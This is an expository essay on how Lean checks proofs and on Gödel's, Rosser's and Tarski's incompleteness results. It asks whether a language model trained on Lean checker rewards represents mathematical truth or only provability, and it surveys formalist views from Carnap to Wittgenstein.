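# Incompleteness and the gap between provability in a proof assistant and mathematical truth

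## The question, and the logic it needs

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, and its users have since built a large shared library of definitions and theorems. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are also proof assistants. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, part of Lean's appeal is that it lets mathematicians build on strangers' proofs, since no one can personally verify every result that new work relies on.

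Language models now write Lean proofs too, and Lean's check also serves as a training signal. The model writes a proof of a given statement, Lean accepts or rejects it, and training makes accepted proofs more likely. This signal is a checker reward. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, write the basic rule as a function g, where g(Y) = 1 if the proof Y passes Lean's check and g(Y) = 0 if it fails. The model makes a group of attempts at one statement, and the training procedure scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average from g(Y) and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing proof scores about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from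 this signal.

Developers can refine the rule. Lean reports where a failed proof first went wrong, and Kim and Yun use those reports to reward individual steps as well. Refinement does not always help. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) compared three finer rewards with plain success or failure, and one did slightly better while the other two did slightly worse. Even the plain rule raises a philosophical question. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms and rules that can handle elementary arithmetic leaves some truths about whole numbers unprovable. A model that learns mathematics from Lean's checks gets feedback about proofs in one such system. Does it come to represent mathematical statements as true, or only as provable in Lean?

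### How Lean checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type, which determines what kind of thing it is. The number 3 has the type Nat, the type of whole numbers from 0 up. The function that doubles a number has the type Nat → Nat, because it takes a whole number and returns one. A statement is also a type, and the objects of that type are proofs of the statement. Proving 3 = 3 means constructing an object of type 3 = 3. The statement 3 = 4 is also a type, but it has no objects unless someone adds a false axiom.

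Larger statements follow the same pattern. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "for every number n, such-and-such" is a function that takes any n and returns a proof of the claim about that n. Checking a proof therefore comes down to checking the type of an expression, which is a mechanical job. A minimal example, close to one in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), shows the form:

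```
theorem swap_eq (m n : Nat) (h : m = n) : n = m := by
  exact h.symm
```

The first line states the theorem: given two numbers m and n, and a proof h that m = n, it follows that n = m. The second line proves this by reversing h. `exact` is a tactic, a command that builds part of a proof for the writer. More powerful tactics search for proofs or run long calculations.

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes such a text. Lean first parses it. The elaborator then translates it into a much simpler core language, filling in everything the writer left implicit. For the example, the result is a function that takes m, n and h and returns a proof of n = m. The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof passes, then works out the type of this proof and compares it with the statement. Many bad attempts never reach the kernel, because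 a tactic that fails produces an error during elaboration.

Only the kernel has to be correct. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, cites a principle named after the Dutch mathematician de Bruijn, which says that however complicated the search for a proof, the result should be an object that a small program can check, so that bugs in the search do no harm. MIT (2026) course notes on Lean compare this object to a cryptographic certificate, which one party may produce by any means and another can verify with little computation. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person, a tactic or a model found it. The official kernel is written in C++, and developers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself. The Lean version can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library, running 20 to 50% slower than the official kernel.

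### Accepted, derivable, true, and what the model represents

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35, which is correct but not interesting. Suppose a model submits a proof of this sum and Lean accepts it. Four separate things may then be true.

The proof is *accepted*, meaning that a particular program passed it on a particular occasion. The kernel calculated 17 + 18, got 35, and found the same number on both sides. Acceptance depends on circumstances. In Kim and Yun's training runs, Lean had fifteen seconds to check a proof, so a valid proof that needed sixteen would presumably have scored 0.

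The statement is *derivable*, which means that a proof of it exists in a named formal system, whether or not anyone has found it. The system here is Lean's theory, the axioms and rules that the kernel is meant to implement. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) calls this theory CIC⁺. It consists of the Calculus of Inductive Constructions, which also underlies Rocq, together with a form of the axiom of choice, the principle that statements which imply each other are equal, and the principle that any two proofs of one statement count as the same.

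Many derivable statements have never been accepted by a proof assistant because nobody has submitted a proof. The Lean Language Reference also notes that a contrived input can make the type checker run forever, though as far as Lean's developers know, this has happened only when somebody set out to cause it. A proof assistant can also accept a statement that is not derivable. A bug in the kernel could lead Lean to accept 17 + 18 = 36, and so could an unfinished proof. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and it treats each use of `sorry` as a new axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor's check marks still appear beside a theorem when something it depends on contains a `sorry`. To find out, a user has to ask Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem. If an imported file "proves" 17 + 18 = 36 with `sorry`, theorems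 that rest on the false sum still get their check marks.

The statement is also *true*, because seventeen things and eighteen more make thirty-five. An arithmetic claim is true if it holds for the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and this definition involves no program or system of axioms.

Lastly, training leaves the model in some internal state that shows in what it does. For example, it writes 17 + 18 = 35 when the sum comes up and builds further steps on it. The *content* of that state is what the state represents as being the case. For comparison, a schoolchild who has learned sums from a teacher's ticks may believe that 17 and 18 make 35, or only that "35" is the answer that earns a tick. As long as the teacher makes no mistakes, the child will write the same thing either way.

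### The logical vocabulary

A *formal system* is a language with axioms and rules of inference such that a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. The list of axioms may be infinite, provided a machine can recognise its members. Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order system for whole numbers, has infinitely many axioms because it includes an instance of the principle of induction for each formula with a free variable. ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, is far stronger and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

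A system is *consistent* if it never derives both a statement and its negation. This matters because an inconsistent system derives every statement. In Lean, consistency means that the type named False has no objects unless somebody adds an axiom.

A system is *sound* if it derives only truths, or only truths of some stated kind. Soundness is stronger than consistency. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC derives a contradiction", even though that axiom is false. Bresolin and Mamino use the enlarged system as an example of one whose proofs would hardly persuade anybody.

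A consistent system can contain such an axiom because PA's axioms hold for more than one structure. They hold for the ordinary numbers, which logicians call the *standard numbers*, but also for structures that contain all the standard numbers plus extra elements larger than every one of them. In a structure that satisfies the strange axiom, the "number" that encodes a proof of a contradiction is one of these extra elements, and it corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down. Bresolin and Mamino point out that Lean can itself construct such a structure, with its own objects serving as the whole numbers, and that these differ from Lean's type Nat. In arithmetic, "true" always means true of the standard numbers.

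A statement is *independent* of a system if the system proves neither the statement nor its negation. What independence implies about a statement's truth depends on the statement's form, as two old conjectures about prime numbers show.

Goldbach's conjecture, from a 1742 letter to Leonhard Euler, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 12 is 5 + 7. A machine can check any one even number by trying every pair of smaller primes, and the search always ends. A *Π1 sentence* (Π is the Greek capital pi) is a claim that every whole number passes a given test that a machine can always finish, so Goldbach's conjecture is Π1. A *Σ1 sentence* (Σ is the Greek capital sigma) is a claim that some whole number passes such a test. The denial of Goldbach's conjecture is Σ1: some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes.

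If a Σ1 sentence is true, some particular number makes it true, and even a system with very weak arithmetical axioms can reproduce the finite calculation that confirms it. So PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. It follows that if Goldbach's conjecture is false, PA refutes it. A proof that the conjecture is independent of PA would therefore also show that it is true. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but no number of confirmed cases amounts to a proof.

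The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 17 and 19 or 41 and 43. Bresolin and Mamino write it as a Lean type expressing that for every a there is a b such that, for all c and d, the product (c + 2)(d + 2) equals neither a + b nor a + b + 2. Every composite number is a product of two numbers that are each at least 2, so this condition means that a + b and a + b + 2 are both prime. (The numbers 0 and 1 also satisfy the condition, but this doesn't matter because the claim must hold for arbitrarily large a.) An object of this type would be a proof of the conjecture.

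The twin prime conjecture, which says that a twin pair lies beyond every number, does not have the Π1 form. To test a single number, a machine has to search for a twin pair beyond it, and if there is none, the search runs forever without reporting the failure. Logicians class claims of the form "for every number there is a number such that…" as Π2, and Davis (1998), in *Syntactic vs semantic classification of math statements*, calls the conjecture evidently Π2. He adds that some Π1 statements, believed true on probabilistic grounds, imply it. Limiting the search is one way to get a Π1 statement that implies the conjecture. For example, "for every n from 7 on, a twin pair lies between n and 2n" can be tested for each n by a search that always ends.

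With a Π2 statement, independence no longer settles the truth. Fornasiero (2021), in *Is the twin prime conjecture independent of Peano Arithmetic?*, constructed a formula that makes this vivid. ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, derives that the formula is independent of PA. It also derives that the formula is equivalent to the twin prime conjecture. So mathematicians know that PA cannot decide the formula, and they still do not know whether it is true. (The formula is not the conjecture itself, and whether PA can decide the conjecture remains open.)

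### The argument in three premises

A checker-trained model's state about a statement p could represent that p (the *truth reading*) or that p is derivable in the checker's system (the *provability reading*). The argument for the provability reading has three premises.

1. *Reward premise.* Training reinforces the model's state about p just when the proof assistant accepts a proof of p.
2. *Content premise.* The content of a state is the condition that explains the success the state brought.
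3. *Gap premise.* Derivable and true come apart.

The conclusion is that the state's content is only "p is derivable in this system".

Under the reward premise, success is an accepted proof. When the program works as intended, the model succeeds because p has a proof in Lean's theory. Several philosophical theories of content support some version of the content premise, on which the state represents whatever explains the success, in this case that p has such a proof. The gap premise matters because, if exactly the derivable statements were true, the two readings would agree about when the model was right, and the choice between them would make little practical difference.

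The truth and provability readings could disagree about Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose the conjecture is true but Lean's theory does not derive it, and a model, after long training on other statements, comes to treat it as settled. The model is then right on the truth reading but wrong on the provability reading, which takes it to represent that a proof exists. An unsound system would produce the opposite case. If ZFC is consistent, a model trained on proofs in ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC derives a contradiction" would be right about that axiom on the provability reading and wrong on the truth reading.

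A formalist, who sees mathematics as working out the consequences of axioms, can reply that there is no gap, because mathematical truth is the same thing as derivability.

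## What Gödel and Tarski proved (1930 to 1936)

The case for a gap between truth and derivability rests on theorems that Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and J. Barkley Rosser proved between 1930 and 1936. These theorems grew out of a formalist project that the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed in 1921 to settle the foundations of mathematics for good. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (Zach 2005) describes the project's two steps. Mathematicians would first write classical mathematics as a formal system, then prove that system consistent by "finitary" means, that is, by reasoning about finite objects such as strings of symbols without appealing to infinite sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Paul Bernays, Wilhelm Ackermann, John von Neumann and Jacques Herbrand all contributed to the project during the 1920s.

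A consistent system can contain false axioms, but Hilbert had a reason to ask only for consistency. According to a University of Birmingham text, he called statements of the Π1 form "real" and the rest of infinitary mathematics "ideal". He compared the ideal part to the complex numbers, which mathematicians use to reach results about ordinary numbers. If the whole system is consistent, every real statement it derives is true, whatever ideal steps the proof uses.

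### What a finite calculation can settle

Hilbert's observation depends on the fact that even a very weak system derives every true Σ1 sentence. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) uses one such system, R₀. Its axioms give the correct sum and product for each pair of particular numbers, and they include every true inequality between particular numbers, such as 3 ≠ 4. For each particular n, there is also an axiom that the numbers below n are exactly 0, 1, and so on up to n − 1. R₀ has no principle of induction.

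R₀ proves every true sentence that concerns only numbers below some fixed limit, and refutes every false one. For example, the axiom for "below 7" reduces the sentence "no two numbers between 2 and 6 multiply to 7" to a finite list of cases, and the axioms for products and inequalities settle each case.

A Σ1 sentence, by contrast, sets no limit on the size of the number that passes its test. A machine's successful run on a given number is a finite list of steps, which a single number can encode. The Σ1 sentence therefore amounts to "some number encodes a successful run of the test", and checking one proposed encoding involves only numbers below a fixed limit. If the sentence is true, a particular number encodes a successful run. R₀ can prove that it does, and the Σ1 sentence follows.

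Hilbert's observation is now easy to prove. Let F be a consistent system that includes these axioms, and suppose that F derives a Π1 sentence P. If P were false, some number would fail its test, so the denial of P would be a true Σ1 sentence. F would then derive both P and its denial, so it would be inconsistent. So P is true. The reasoning used for Goldbach's conjecture and PA also shows that any Π1 sentence independent of F is true.

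If Lean's theory is consistent, every Π1 sentence it proves is true, which limits the gap between provability and truth. A model that correctly calls such a sentence provable would therefore also be correct to call it true. Gödel showed that the converse fails, since a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove every true Π1 sentence.

### Turning proofs into numbers

In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931), Gödel worked with a system based on Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. He first assigned a number to every formula and every proof.

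Expressions can be numbered in many ways. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2. The formula 0 = 0 corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these numbers as exponents of the first three primes gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the important thing is that a machine can convert expressions to numbers and back.

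Whether a text is a proof of a formula is now a question about two numbers. Let ⌜A⌝ be the code number of the formula A, and let Prf(x, y) be the arithmetical formula that holds when x encodes a proof in F of the formula with code y. A machine can always decide whether Prf holds of two given numbers, because proofs in a formal system can be checked mechanically. The *provability predicate* Prov(y) abbreviates "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". For any formula A, Prov(⌜A⌝) is a Σ1 sentence. If F derives A, this sentence is true, and F derives it too because F derives every true Σ1 sentence.

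### The sentence G

Gödel next needed a sentence that is true exactly when F does not derive it. The *diagonal lemma* gives a way to construct such sentences. It states that for any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that F derives "D if and only if A(⌜D⌝)". Gödel proved the case he needed, and Rudolf Carnap seems to have been the first to find the general version, in 1934.

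Let B(x) be a formula that holds of a number n exactly when A holds of the code of the sentence formed by putting n in place of the variable in the formula with code n. Let b be the code of B, and let D be the sentence B(b). By the definition of B, D holds exactly when A holds of the code of the sentence formed by putting b in place of the variable in the formula with code b. That formula is B, so the sentence formed is B(b), which is D. Thus D holds exactly when A holds of the code of D. F can carry out this calculation, so it derives the equivalence.

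The lemma establishes only that D and A(⌜D⌝) are both true or both false, not that they have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises caution about the common description of D as a sentence that says of itself that it has the property A.

Applied to the formula "not Prov(x)", the lemma yields a sentence G for which F derives

G if and only if not Prov(⌜G⌝).

Suppose F derives G. Then F also derives Prov(⌜G⌝), because it derives every true Σ1 sentence. Since F proves that G is equivalent to "not Prov(⌜G⌝)", it also derives "not G". So if F is consistent, it does not derive G.

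If F refuted G, it would derive Prov(⌜G⌝), which amounts to "some number encodes a proof of G". No number does, as the previous paragraph showed, so F would have derived a false Σ1 sentence. A Σ1-sound system derives no such sentence, so it cannot refute G, and G is independent of it. Gödel assumed the stronger condition of ω-consistency, which requires that F never derives "some number has this property" while also deriving, for each particular number, that the number lacks it.

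Consistency alone is not enough here. ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC derives a contradiction" is again an example. Even if this system is consistent, it proves that it derives a contradiction, and hence that it derives every sentence, including its own G. It therefore refutes G. The University of Nottingham's Lean course notes, *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem*, treat the two halves of the proof as symmetric and assume only consistency, which overlooks such systems.

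Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by changing the predicate. His predicate RProv(x) holds when some number y encodes a proof of the formula with code x and no number smaller than y encodes a proof of its negation. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R such that F proves R is equivalent to "not RProv(⌜R⌝)".

- Suppose F derives R, by a proof with code n. F is consistent, so no number encodes a proof of "not R". F can check the numbers below n one at a time and confirm this for each. It then derives RProv(⌜R⌝), and so "not R", which is a contradiction.
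- Suppose F derives "not R", by a proof with code m. F can check that no number up to m encodes a proof of R. Any number beyond m comes too late, because m is smaller and encodes a proof of the negation. So F derives "not RProv(⌜R⌝)", and with it R, which is again a contradiction.

A consistent F therefore neither proves nor refutes R. With Rosser's change, Gödel's *first incompleteness theorem* is that every consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic has independent sentences. Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms and no induction, is enough. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a larger system that has a new sentence of the same kind, so the theorem does not identify any truth that no system can derive. The theorem does not apply to the theory of whole numbers with addition alone or to Tarski's axiomatisation of Euclidean geometry. Both are complete, because neither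 can express enough about multiplication of whole numbers to encode proofs.

### The second theorem

A system F that derives 0 ≠ 1 is consistent exactly when it does not derive 0 = 1, so its consistency can be written as the arithmetical sentence "not Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝)", called Con(F). Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem* states that a consistent F with enough arithmetic does not derive Con(F).

The proof needs a little more from the provability predicate than the first theorem did. Cheng (2020), in *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, lists the three standard *derivability conditions*, for all sentences A and B:

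- D1: if F derives A, then F derives Prov(⌜A⌝).
- D2: F derives "if Prov(⌜A → B⌝) and Prov(⌜A⌝), then Prov(⌜B⌝)".
- D3: F derives "if Prov(⌜A⌝), then Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝)⌝)".

D1 follows from the fact about Σ1 sentences. D2 reflects the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B". D3 takes the most work to prove because it requires formalizing the argument for D1 within F, which takes some induction.

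The consequences of G being derivable can be worked out inside F. F derives "if G, then not Prov(⌜G⌝)", so by D1 and D2 it derives that if G is derivable, then so is "not Prov(⌜G⌝)". By D3, F derives that if G is derivable, then so is Prov(⌜G⌝). A sentence and its negation would then both be derivable, and so would 0 = 1. F therefore derives "if Prov(⌜G⌝), then not Con(F)", and hence "if Con(F), then not Prov(⌜G⌝)". Since "not Prov(⌜G⌝)" is equivalent to G in F, F would derive G if it derived Con(F). A consistent F does not derive G, so it does not derive Con(F) either.

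The converse is simpler. A system that derives 0 = 1 derives everything, including G, and F can derive this fact. So F derives that G and Con(F) are equivalent. Cheng uses this equivalence to show that F cannot refute G exactly when F remains consistent with Con(F) added as an axiom.

The second theorem depends on the derivability conditions. Suppose F is consistent and we express its consistency as "not RProv(⌜0 = 1⌝)", using Rosser's predicate. F proves 0 ≠ 1, and it can also prove that no number up to the code of that proof encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Rosser's definition rules out any larger number, because a smaller one already encodes a proof of the negation. So F proves this version of its own consistency. RProv and Prov hold of exactly the same sentences, but the second theorem applies only to Prov. Logicians therefore say that the theorem depends on how a formula describes provability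 as well as on which sentences it picks out.

Gödel told Carnap of his results in Vienna on 26 August 1930 and mentioned the first theorem in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September. Von Neumann, who was in the audience, wrote to him on 20 November that he had found a remarkable consequence, the unprovability of consistency. Gödel had already announced it in an October abstract, which covered *Principia Mathematica*, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory and the systems that Ackermann and von Neumann were studying. The result was a serious problem for Hilbert's programme, which aimed to prove mathematics consistent by finitary reasoning. If one of these systems can formalize all finitary reasoning, as most logicians think, then that reasoning cannot prove the system or any stronger one consistent. Zach still credits the programme with many partial successes.

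### Why G is true

Textbooks often call G "true but unprovable", and seeing that it is true takes a short argument rather than special insight. G is equivalent to the Π1 sentence "no number encodes a proof of G". If F is consistent, no proof of G exists in F, so no number encodes one and G is true.

G is true only if F is consistent. F itself derives that G and Con(F) are equivalent, so anyone who knows that G is true is in a position to know that F is consistent. If ZFC is inconsistent, its G is false but still derivable, because an inconsistent system derives every sentence. Most mathematicians trust PA because its axioms plainly hold of the whole numbers. Their confidence in ZFC has to rest on something less direct, perhaps their understanding of what sets are, or the fact that nobody has found a contradiction in about a century of use.

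The gap premise therefore depends on consistency. If a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true but the system does not prove it, so we have exactly as much reason to believe in this gap as we have to believe that the system is consistent.

### Why consistency is not enough for twin primes

A finite calculation can show that a false Π1 sentence is false, but this does not hold for the twin prime conjecture. If the conjecture is false, there are no twin primes above some number N, and no single calculation can show this. The denial of the conjecture is then true, but it does not have the Σ1 form, so PA is not guaranteed to prove it. If PA does not prove it, PA plus the twin prime conjecture is a consistent system that proves a falsehood. In any structure that satisfies the axioms of this system, the twin primes above N are all among the extra elements that lie beyond the standard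 numbers.

If a system never derives a false Σ1 sentence, then every Π2 sentence it derives is true. Suppose such a system derives the twin prime conjecture, which is a Π2 sentence. For each number a, it also derives "some twin pair lies beyond a". That sentence is Σ1, so it is true. Since this holds for every a, the conjecture is true. Sentences with longer alternations of "for every" and "there is" require soundness at correspondingly higher levels.

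Bresolin and Mamino chose the twin prime conjecture as their example for this reason. They imagine a mathematician who has a Lean proof of the conjecture and accepts that Lean's theory is consistent, but who still has to ask whether what Lean proves about numbers is true.

### Truth has no arithmetical definition

Gödel's published proof avoids the notion of truth, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he had started from it. In 1930 he was trying to advance Hilbert's programme by reducing the consistency of analysis to that of arithmetic, and his attempt needed a definition of truth. He ran into paradoxes like the liar paradox and concluded that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Many philosophers around him in Vienna regarded truth as suspect, so he reworked the argument in terms of proofs alone. The result about truth is usually named after the Polish logician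 Alfred Tarski, who published it in 1933.

By *Tarski's theorem*, no arithmetical formula True(x) holds of exactly the codes of the true arithmetical sentences. Suppose there were such a formula. The diagonal lemma, applied to "not True(x)", gives a sentence L that is true if and only if True(⌜L⌝) is false. But by assumption True(⌜L⌝) holds exactly when L is true, so L would be true if and only if it was not, which is a contradiction.

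Derivability, unlike truth, can be defined in the language of arithmetic, because every formal system has a formula Prov(x) that defines it. The derivable sentences and the true ones therefore cannot be the same, whatever axioms a proof assistant uses. This argument proves that the gap exists without identifying a particular sentence in it. If the system is sound, the gap consists of true sentences that the system does not derive.

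A machine can list the derivable sentences of a system by generating one proof after another, but no machine can list exactly the truths of arithmetic, because any set a machine can list is definable in arithmetic and the set of truths is not. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can decide, for every sentence, whether it follows from given axioms. A model's failure to prove a statement, even after a thousand attempts, does not show that no proof exists.

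Tarski's theorem still allows two kinds of truth definition. Arithmetic can define truth for a restricted class of its own sentences. A Σ1 sentence is true exactly when some number encodes a successful run of its test, and one formula can express this for all Σ1 sentences. A richer language can also define truth for a poorer one, as Lean can define what it is for any sentence in the language of PA to hold of the type Nat. But if Lean's theory is consistent, Lean cannot define a predicate on the codes of all Lean statements and prove, for each statement, that the predicate holds of its code if and only if the statement holds.

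### The theorems applied to Lean

Lean's theory meets the conditions of both theorems because a machine can check its proofs and it contains far more than the required arithmetic. The University of Nottingham notes sketch how a user could carry out Gödel's construction in Lean by defining a type of codes for formulas, then a predicate Prove on those codes, and then the statement "not Prove(⌜False⌝)". This statement means that no proof of False exists in Lean's theory, and it is equivalent to a Π1 sentence about numbers. If Lean's theory is consistent, the statement is true but has no proof in Lean's theory.

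The statement "Not False" looks similar but is trivial to prove in Lean. It is the type of functions from proofs of False to proofs of False, so the function that returns its input is a proof of it. This proof gives no information about consistency, since it would also work in an inconsistent system.

As long as Lean's theory is consistent and the kernel implements it correctly, a model that learns from checker reward will never earn a reward for proving the coded statement. If the model still comes to treat the statement as settled, it is right on the truth reading and wrong on the provability reading. Goldbach's conjecture would produce this disagreement only if it were true and underivable, whereas here the consistency of Lean's theory is enough. The statement is only about the theory, though, and a kernel bug could let through a proof of False even if the theory is consistent.

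### Machine-checked proofs of the theorems

People have been checking proofs of Gödel's theorems by machine for forty years. Saitou and Noguchi trace the work back to Shankar in 1986. Earlier machine-checked proofs of the second theorem made compromises. O'Connor's took several of the necessary facts as axioms, and Paulson's worked with finite sets instead of numbers. Saitou and Noguchi report what they believe is the first complete machine-checked proof of both theorems carried out entirely within arithmetic. Their proofs, written in Lean 4 without AI-generated code, have contained no `sorry` since 4 September 2024.

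The second theorem is hard to check because of D3, which requires reasoning inside F about what F derives. To write this out directly, they would have had to work in "a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system". They took a detour through structures. They considered an arbitrary structure satisfying IΣ₁, a weaker version of PA that allows induction only for Σ1 formulas, and showed that the required sentences hold in it. An older theorem of Gödel's, the completeness theorem, guarantees that a sentence true in every structure satisfying some axioms is derivable from those axioms. (Completeness there is a property of the rules of logic, and has nothing to do with a system's settling every question.)

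Their Lean version of the first theorem applies to any Σ1-sound system that extends R₀ and has mechanically recognisable axioms. Their version of the second applies to consistent systems that extend IΣ₁. They also checked Rosser's version and Tarski's theorem, and they proved in Lean that PA is sound for Σ1 sentences and therefore consistent, which PA itself cannot prove.

A sentence can also be derivable in a system when all its proofs are too long for a proof assistant to accept. Such sentences come from changing "no number encodes a proof of this sentence" to "no number below a certain bound encodes a proof of this sentence". A Σ1-sound system derives the new sentence, because it can check every number below the bound, but every proof has a code at least as large as the bound. Saitou and Noguchi proved this for bounds that grow extremely fast with a starting number. The bound for 3 is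 already 2²⁵⁶. In their coding, a text of n characters has a code of roughly 2ⁿ, so for a large enough starting number no person could write out a proof of the sentence, and no computer could check one.

Both incompleteness theorems also appear in *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formalised mathematics. Saitou and Noguchi had Lean check a theorem that states the gap premise explicitly: for every system of the kind described, some arithmetical sentence is true of the natural numbers but not derivable in the system. "True" is defined here in Lean, in terms of the type Nat, and Lean accepted the theorem because it has a proof in Lean's theory. A formalist can therefore grant the theorem and still ask whether it shows more than that one system derives sentences another does not.

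## The view that mathematical truth is provability (1934 to today)

The formalist idea that mathematical truth is limited to what can be proved has had defenders since shortly after Gödel published his incompleteness theorems. Some tie truth to one formal system, while others tie it to proofs that no machine could check. Whether the idea challenges the premise that truth differs from provability in a proof assistant depends on which version is meant.

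### Truth as a product of rules

Rudolf Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics. Carnap's *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934) argues that the rules of a language settle which mathematical sentences hold, so nobody has to suppose that the sentences describe abstract objects. Anyone may choose the rules, a freedom Carnap called the principle of tolerance and summed up as "In logic, there are no morals".

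Gödel, who read a draft of the book in 1932, had already ruled out the simplest version of the idea, that the mathematical truths are the derivable sentences. Carnap understood this, and considered three ways to decide whether a sentence is valid. The best would be a mechanical procedure that settles every sentence, but Gödel's results made the search look hopeless to him. Derivation from axioms is enough for most practical purposes but misses some valid sentences, so Carnap turned to the third way, rules that may have infinitely many premises.

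A system may derive "0 passes the test", "1 passes the test" and so on for each number, yet be unable to derive "every number passes the test". Carnap added a rule, now called the *ω-rule*, by which the general sentence follows from all the particular ones taken together. If F is consistent, it derives, for each number n, that n does not encode a proof of Gödel's sentence G, and the ω-rule then yields G.

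The rule also settles the twin prime conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the system can derive "some twin pair lies beyond a" for each number a by a finite calculation, and one use of the rule then gives the conjecture. If it is false, there is some number N beyond which no twin pairs lie. For each number above N, the system can prove that the number does not begin a twin pair, and the rule gives "no twin pair lies beyond N", which refutes the conjecture. Repeated uses of the rule settle every arithmetical sentence in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2011), even Robinson arithmetic derives every arithmetical truth once it has the ω-rule. Carnap called a sentence *analytic* if it is valid by such rules and *contradictory* if every sentence follows from it, and he held that every purely mathematical sentence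 is one or the other. His example was Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had then proved or refuted.

The ω-rule requires infinitely many premises, which nobody can write out and no machine can check. A language with this rule is therefore not a formal system in Gödel's sense, so his theorem does not apply to it. The rule also takes exactly one premise for each ordinary whole number, so anyone who states it already relies on those numbers.

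Carnap's account of his second, richer language, which covers classical mathematics, relies on even more. Sentences in this language can generalize over all properties of numbers, including properties that the language cannot define. Carnap therefore could not count such a sentence as analytic just because it holds for every definable property. Following a suggestion of Gödel's, he required it to hold for every property, definable or not. Tarski remarked in 1936 that this definition is semantic, meaning that it concerns what the sentences are about, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* endorses the remark.

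Carnap himself proved that some sentence is analytic in this second language but not derivable in it. He also showed that no consistent language can define "analytic" for itself, and he concluded that mathematics "requires an infinite series of ever richer languages". Awodey (2017), in *Carnap and the invariance of logical truth*, finds it puzzling that critics keep raising incompleteness as an objection to a book that treats it so carefully. For Carnap, then, truth is a product of rules, but no proof assistant can implement all of them.

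Jared Warren's *Shadows of Syntax* (2020) is the fullest modern defence of this approach. Warren argues that our conventions for using words explain why logical and mathematical claims are true and how we know them. On his account, Peano's axioms work as rules for using "number", and following the rules makes the axioms true. An obvious objection is that no way of talking could bring infinitely many numbers into existence. Warren replies that "there is" also gets its meaning from rules of inference, so anyone who follows the rules for both expressions speaks truly when they say there are infinitely many numbers.

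### Truth inside one system

The American logician Haskell Curry came closest to simply identifying truth with derivability. In *Outlines of a formalist philosophy of mathematics*, Curry (1951) held that a basic statement of a formal system is true when it is derivable in that system. On this view, mathematics is the study of what can be derived in formal systems, and to assert that 17 + 18 = 35 is, after philosophical analysis, to assert that a certain formula is derivable. He treated the choice of a system as a separate question of whether the system is acceptable for some purpose.

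On this view, mathematicians are not doing what they seem to be doing, since set theorists make conjectures about sets and rarely about strings of symbols. Critics also objected that if mathematics is the "science of formal systems", there was no mathematics until formal systems appeared, a little over a century ago. Seldin, in *Curry's Formalism as Structuralism*, replies that this definition dates from 1939 and that Curry's later work escapes the criticism. Lercher (2023), in *Curry's Critique of the Syntactic Concept of Formal System and Methodological Autonomy*, agrees with Seldin that Curry was a structuralist, someone who thinks that mathematics describes structures, whatever objects make them up.

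Ludwig Wittgenstein also spoke of truth within a system, in notes published after his death as *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. He imagines a visitor who has constructed a sentence P in Russell's symbolism. The visitor can interpret P as "P is not provable in Russell's system", and asks whether he must therefore call P both true and unprovable. Wittgenstein's reply depends on what "true" means. If P is provable in Russell's system, then it is true "in the Russell sense", and the visitor has to withdraw his interpretation of P. P can be false in some other sense and still be provable in Russell's system. The mailing-list post *FOM posting-Wittgenstein?* quotes Wittgenstein's comparison: "What is called 'losing' in chess may constitute winning in another game."

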